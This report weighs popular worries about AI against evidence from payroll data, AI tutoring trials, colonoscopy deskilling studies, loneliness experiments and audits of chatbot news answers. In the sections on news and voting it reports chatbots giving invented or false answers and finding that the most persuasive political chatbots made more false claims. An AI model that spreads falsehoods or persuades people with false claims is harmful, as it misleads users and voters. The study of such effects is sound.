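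These figures don't show that the 41% are wrong, because Annenberg's question had no time limit. It also covered hours, which the payroll data barely measure. A full-time worker who loses overtime still counts as employed at the same base pay. Annenberg could test the worry by asking the same people a year later whether they had lost work, and comparing those who had been worried with those who hadn't.

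The claims about total employment in 10 and 20 years can't be tested yet. Growing employment in 2026 is weak evidence about 2036 or 2046, because AI systems are still improving and many firms have only begun to use them. It is evidence against the claim that AI has already caused mass unemployment.

Even in 2036, job counts alone won't show whether people were right to worry. The United States could have more jobs than today because its population has grown, but fewer than it would have had without AI, and the survey questions don't make clear which comparison applies. Comparing exposed and less exposed occupations won't show AI's effect on total employment either, because AI can also affect the less exposed ones. For example, if AI makes companies more productive and they spend the gains on new buildings, construction workers will benefit even though AI hardly affects their own tasks.

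In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years, and 56% of the British public agreed. In the American payroll data, young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI, a rough stand-in for those jobs, has fallen by about 3% a year since November 2022. To halve from its 2022 level by mid-2030, it would have to fall by about 13% a year from now on. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where Brynjolfsson works, updates its figures every month, so a fall that fast would show up long before 2030.

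## Worries about thinking, relationships and false information compared with the evidence

Payroll records can test at least part of the worry about jobs, but governments keep no monthly record of how well people think, how close their friendships are or how many false things they believe. The evidence on these worries therefore comes mostly from experiments with particular products. The worries are widespread. Bonk reports in *Americans have majorly soured on AI this year, Pew poll finds* (2026) that Americans in Pew's October survey were especially wary of AI's effects on news and on human relationships.

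### AI tutors in classrooms

In a 2025 survey, more than 70% of American parents and teachers were concerned that AI may weaken students' academic skills, as Strömberg, Lei and Wu note in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (2026). This worry is easier to check than most because schools already test their students.

The trials of 2026 had very different results. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. The researchers randomly chose half the classrooms in each school and grade to use a tutoring mode of Google's chatbot Gemini in half of their lessons for eight weeks, while the other classrooms had ordinary lessons. An outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the tests. Students in the Gemini classrooms gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a student from the middle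 of the group to about the 60th percentile.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true gain could be tiny or very large. Stronger students gained more, and the researchers estimate that a student who started one standard deviation below the average gained only about 0.06. The Gemini classrooms also had shared tablets or computers and a new lesson format, so the trial can't separate the chatbot's effect from theirs. Google was testing its own product, although it registered its analysis plan in advance.

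Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, found much smaller gains over a longer period. For two school years, they randomly assigned grades in 18 Tennessee middle schools to practise mathematics on the website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which gives hints and withholds answers. The students were behind in mathematics and practised in daily remedial sessions, while other grades kept their usual remedial teaching. The program raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about the gain expected from earlier studies of Khan Academy without an AI tutor.

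The students hardly used the tutor. Although 96% tried it, the median student sent it a message on only a third of practice days, and 14.5% of all messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. So the trial is decent evidence that giving students a tutor does little harm and little good, but weak evidence about the effects of regular AI tutoring.

The worst result came from a University of Maryland study, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 30 instructors and 2,379 students, and randomly gave half the instructors an AI tutor for their courses. Among sections of the same course, students whose instructors had the tutor got final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower, and their recorded participation in online course activities was 0.90 standard deviations lower. Across all courses, grades were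 0.29 standard deviations lower, which was not significant at the usual 95% level.

Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students who had access ever opened the tutor. If the tutor harmed only those students, each would have had to lose about 2.5 standard deviations (0.37 / 0.15), an implausible drop that would take a typical student to the bottom 1% of the class. Liu and colleagues say that readers must consider the wider use of AI at the university. An official tutor might, for example, have made students feel freer to use ChatGPT for their assignments.

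Differences between instructors are at least as likely an explanation. There were only thirty instructors, and they grade differently and set different numbers of online quizzes. With 79 students each and a tenth of the variation in grades lying between instructors, the design effect is 1 + 78 × 0.1 = 8.8. By the standard sample-size formula, the trial could then reliably detect only effects of about 0.34 standard deviations or more. Comparing instructors of the same course helps, but much of a 0.37 difference could still come from which instructors were in which group.

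In contrast, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), reporting on a larger trial of 7,200 students, found a learning gain of 0.32 standard deviations, mostly on supervised exams. These exams measure learning better than course grades because students can't use AI in them. However, some of the researchers designed the AI tools they tested, and instructors who volunteer for such a project probably put in more effort than most would.

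### Homework without supervision

Most students who use AI do so at home with an ordinary chatbot, without a teacher supervising. Strömberg and colleagues studied this kind of use in a county in central China, using up to 30 months of records on 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12. They asked students when they had started using AI, then compared the change in each new user's scores with the change among students who never used it.

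After six months, AI users' homework scores were 18% higher, and an assignment took them 45 minutes, down from 64. Their scores in monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. Their entrance exam scores fell by 24% for high school and 18% for college, and the full loss took about two years to develop. About 81% of users appeared to be handing their homework to the AI, since they finished much faster than even the quickest non-users. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users had small losses.

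The 20% loss equals 1.4 standard deviations, or roughly half that if measured within a single subject. Even the smaller figure is about twice as large as any effect in the trials above. Students chose whether to use AI, and that choice may have coincided with other changes in their lives. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* gives the example of parents who leave to work elsewhere, which can both lower a child's marks and lead the child to rely on AI. It considers this at most a minor part of the explanation, because students who don't use AI almost never lose 20% of their scores.

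A randomised trial of about 1,000 high school students in Turkey supports the direction of the result. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some of the students unrestricted access to GPT-4 during mathematics practice. These students solved more practice problems but scored 17% lower than other students in an exam taken without GPT-4. A version that gave teacher-written hints avoided this harm.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that even an unrestricted chatbot can help students learn. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, and allowed AI in a randomly chosen half of the sessions. The students with AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on an unaided test straight afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later. The advantage lasted for students who had the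 AI explain things, but was gone a week later among the few who had it write for them.

Differences in study time probably explain much of the gap between the American and Chinese results. The undergraduates studied in a supervised room and earned more if they did well. They spent about as long studying with AI as without, using the time it saved on writing to read more. A teenager who finishes homework 19 minutes early can spend that time on something other than studying.

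Students in the United States seem to be spending less time on homework that AI can do. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Cosyn and Kurd-Misto (2026) used records from ALEKS, a mathematics platform, to compare word problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with interactive graph problems, which they can't. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, time spent on word problems fell by 26.9% among college students, 31.3% among high school students and 9% among middle school students, and didn't detectably change in fifth grade. They also concluded that students were learning less. Both researchers work for McGraw Hill, which sells ALEKS, but the age pattern is hard to explain without chatbots.

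### Why design and supervision matter

The trials differ in country, age and subject, so comparing them can only suggest why their results differ. The most plausible explanation is whether students still had to do the thinking. In Sierra Leone, the teacher set the goals, students worked in pairs, and the class discussed the material afterwards. Only 5% of conversations there were mainly requests for direct answers. At Maryland, almost three-quarters of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work. Only two instructors had the tutor set to guide students towards an answer at the end of the term.

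Some researchers have tested different kinds of guidance. Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, ran two experiments with a study assistant for an econometrics course in Chile. Showing students how to use the assistant mattered more than encouraging them to use it, and raised their chance of passing an exam by 12 percentage points. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, tested an AI tutor with more than 6,000 middle school students. The effects on a later test were most promising when students also had to get three problems right in a row, but those gains were only marginally significant.

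Human supervision of the AI can also help students learn. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* describes a study in which human tutors checked an AI tutor's messages before students saw them. Those students then succeeded on 66% of problems in the next topic, compared with 61% for students who had only human tutors and 56% for students who got fixed hints.

Teachers can also get students to use the tools in the first place. According to LA School Report, students spent two to five minutes a week on one AI tutoring program instead of the planned two 30-minute sessions. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes Goblins, a tutor for which teachers chose the problems. Half of the 6,000 Arizona students with access to it solved at least two problems a week, and they scored 0.11 standard deviations higher in mathematics than similar students who used it less. The difference may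 be because more motivated students used it more.

However, having a teacher in charge doesn't guarantee a good result. Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, reports on a randomised trial in which the teachers used AI. The trial found that this can undermine learning and that students felt less motivated.

### Whether skills fade with use

Adults worry about losing abilities they already have, which researchers call deskilling. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) proposes a measure, λ, defined as the quality of people's unaided decisions after a period of using AI minus what that quality would have been if they had never used it. A negative λ means deskilling. Measuring λ requires a comparison group that never had the AI, and the two best-known studies, both of colonoscopy, lack one.

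Doctors performing a colonoscopy look for growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can highlight suspicious areas on the screen. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers before and after the centers introduced such a system. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures done without AI in the three months before and 22.4% in the three months after. A drop of 6 points would matter a great deal to patients, but differences in the mix of patients or the season may have contributed to it.

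Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, looked for the same loss of skill in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Inexperienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of procedures before using AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal. For experienced doctors, the figures were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. Neither group was significantly worse at the end than at the start.

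The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Polish doctors were all experienced, but only six of the Norwegians were. For those six, Pedersen and colleagues' confidence interval includes both a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish fall, and a small improvement.

Evidence from other work is also mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which software developers who learned a new programming library with AI scored substantially worse on a test taken without it. In another study, an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not that of junior ones.

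The worry that students will learn less when AI does their homework therefore fits the evidence well. The broader worry that AI makes people worse at thinking has little support so far, because hardly anyone has measured adults' unaided abilities over years of use.

### Chatbots and loneliness

In June 2025, half of the Americans Pew surveyed said AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and 5% said it would make them better. In the main experiment on this question, released in March 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, which resembles addiction.

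On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with other people. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so there was no comparison group to show whether these changes would have happened without one. The voice versions seemed a little better than text for people who used them briefly, but that advantage faded with heavier use.

People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the trial. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot but let participants decide how much to use it, so lonely people may have chosen to use it more. Participants averaged only about five minutes a day. The trial was also small for detecting effects of the likely size, with about 327 users for each of the three versions of ChatGPT. A comparison of two versions could reliably detect differences of about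 0.22 standard deviations or more, and somewhat smaller ones after adjusting for people's starting scores.

In a companion analysis, OpenAI used software to search more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for signs of emotional involvement, and surveyed more than 4,000 users. Emotional conversations were rare, and a small group of heavy users had a disproportionate share of them. OpenAI was studying its own product, and the analysis can't show whether these conversations left those users better or worse off.

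Larger studies since then haven't found much benefit or harm for the average user. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues ran trials with 3,532 people, using chatbots adjusted to seek a relationship with the user to varying degrees. Chatbots that did so moderately produced the most attachment, but a month of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness immediately afterward about as much as talking to a person did. A chat can therefore make someone feel less lonely for a short time without improving their psychological or social health over a month.

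In a 2025 survey of 20,847 American adults, Roy Perlis and colleagues found that people who used generative AI every day had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression than those who didn't use it. This may be because depressed people are more likely to turn to chatbots.

Average effects could also hide serious harm to a few people. If 2% of users became half a standard deviation lonelier and nobody else changed, a trial would need about 157,000 people in each group to detect the change in the average. Several families have sued chatbot companies over the suicides of teenagers who had confided in a chatbot. Those cases are reported harms. The trials described here offer little reassurance about teenagers because they recruited adults.

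Design probably matters here as it does in schools. Researchers at Dartmouth built a therapy chatbot called Therabot and tested it on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. After four weeks, symptoms of depression had fallen by 51% on average among those with access, much more than in a group on a waiting list. Staff monitored the conversations and could step in, which doesn't happen with ordinary chatbots. The waiting list was also an easy comparison to beat, because people on it got no attention at all.

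So far, the worry about relationships doesn't match any measured average effect. Consistent with this, most respondents in the Elon University survey who expected AI to increase loneliness hadn't felt that effect themselves. But the worry is about friendships across society over many years, and no study has lasted long enough, or included whole groups of friends, to test it.

### Wrong answers about the news

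A false claim does harm in stages. Someone has to see it and believe it, and may then vote, spend money or refuse a vaccine because of it. Surveys mostly ask whether people have seen false claims. In one, 61% of people in the UK said they had come across false information online.

Chatbots do produce false information about the news. In the largest audit, which the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC organised in 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries checked about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Of all the answers, 31% had significant sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading references, and 20% had significant accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated facts. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers.

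The broadcasters have a stake in the result because chatbots compete with them for audiences. The 45% figure also includes answers that were true but badly sourced, so the 20% figure is closer to what people mean by false information.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tests chatbots with claims it knows to be false. The ten chatbots it tested repeated the claims in 35% of responses in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Much of the increase came from chatbots no longer declining to answer, as they had 31% of the time in 2024. Among the questions they answered, the false share rose from 26% (18 / 69) to 35%. NewsGuard designed some of the prompts to produce falsehoods, so ordinary users would see fewer. Companies have since replaced the models in both audits, and error rates may well be lower now.

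Summaries that people didn't ask for can be wrong too. In December 2024, Apple's software condensed BBC News alerts into a notification that falsely said Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing an insurance executive, had shot himself. Apple suspended its news summaries the following month.

Few people check the sources of AI summaries. Pew tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on a link within the summary in 1% of searches that showed one. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of these searches, compared with 15% of searches without a summary. Many of them presumably got what they needed from the summary. But someone who doesn't open the source has little chance of noticing a mistake, so people probably do come to believe some of the errors in AI summaries, though nobody has measured how often.

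### Fakes, votes and feeds

Before the 2024 elections, many people feared that deepfakes would mislead voters on a large scale. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found 27 AI-made items that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections that summer, and no evidence that they changed a result. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election-related misinformation that its fact-checkers rated that year. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton examined 78 political deepfakes from around the world and judged that half were not made to deceive. They argued that most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI.

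These counts have limits because researchers can't see private messages, fact-checkers rate only what they notice, and Meta was reporting on its own platforms. AI tools have also improved a great deal since 2024. In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a convincing fake news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won easily, so the fake didn't decide the election, though it may have fooled some voters.

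AI may influence voters more through conversation than through fake videos. In one experiment before the 2024 US election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a campaign advertisement. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland moved opposition voters by about 10 points. A British study of nearly 77,000 people found that chatbots persuade mainly by supplying a lot of factual claims, and that the most persuasive ones tended to make more false claims. But researchers recruited and paid the participants to talk politics with a chatbot, which few voters would do unprompted, and a change on a scale doesn't necessarily change a vote.

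The software that ranks posts can also change attitudes. During the 2024 US campaign, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues built a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 consenting users without the company's help. It used a language model to find posts hostile to the other party or to democratic norms, then moved them up or down. After ten days, people who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about 2 points colder. The researchers compared this to about three years of change in American attitudes.

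The Facebook and Instagram experiments of 2020 found no significant change in polarisation over three months. Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts, which may be why they found an effect, and they measured feelings within days. Their experiment bears on false information only indirectly, because posts can be hostile or false without being both. It doesn't show whether the effect lasts or how anyone voted.

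The worry that people will see false information is well founded, and the worry that they will believe it is plausible. The evidence that AI-made falsehoods have changed how people vote is weak. The effect of fraud is clearer, because victims who send money have believed the fake and acted on it.

### Which worry fits best

The worry about learning matches the evidence best. Randomised trials with unaided tests and a large study of ordinary use both find learning losses when AI does the student's work. They also find gains when AI use is supervised, so the worry applies more to the way many students now use AI than to AI in schools generally.

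The worry about false information comes next. Auditors have measured the errors directly, but there is much less evidence about the later steps, on which most of the feared damage depends. The worry about relationships comes last, mainly because trials have found little average change and don't show whether chatbots harm heavy users or attract people who are already struggling. A trial that randomly limited heavy users' time for several months could move it up the list.
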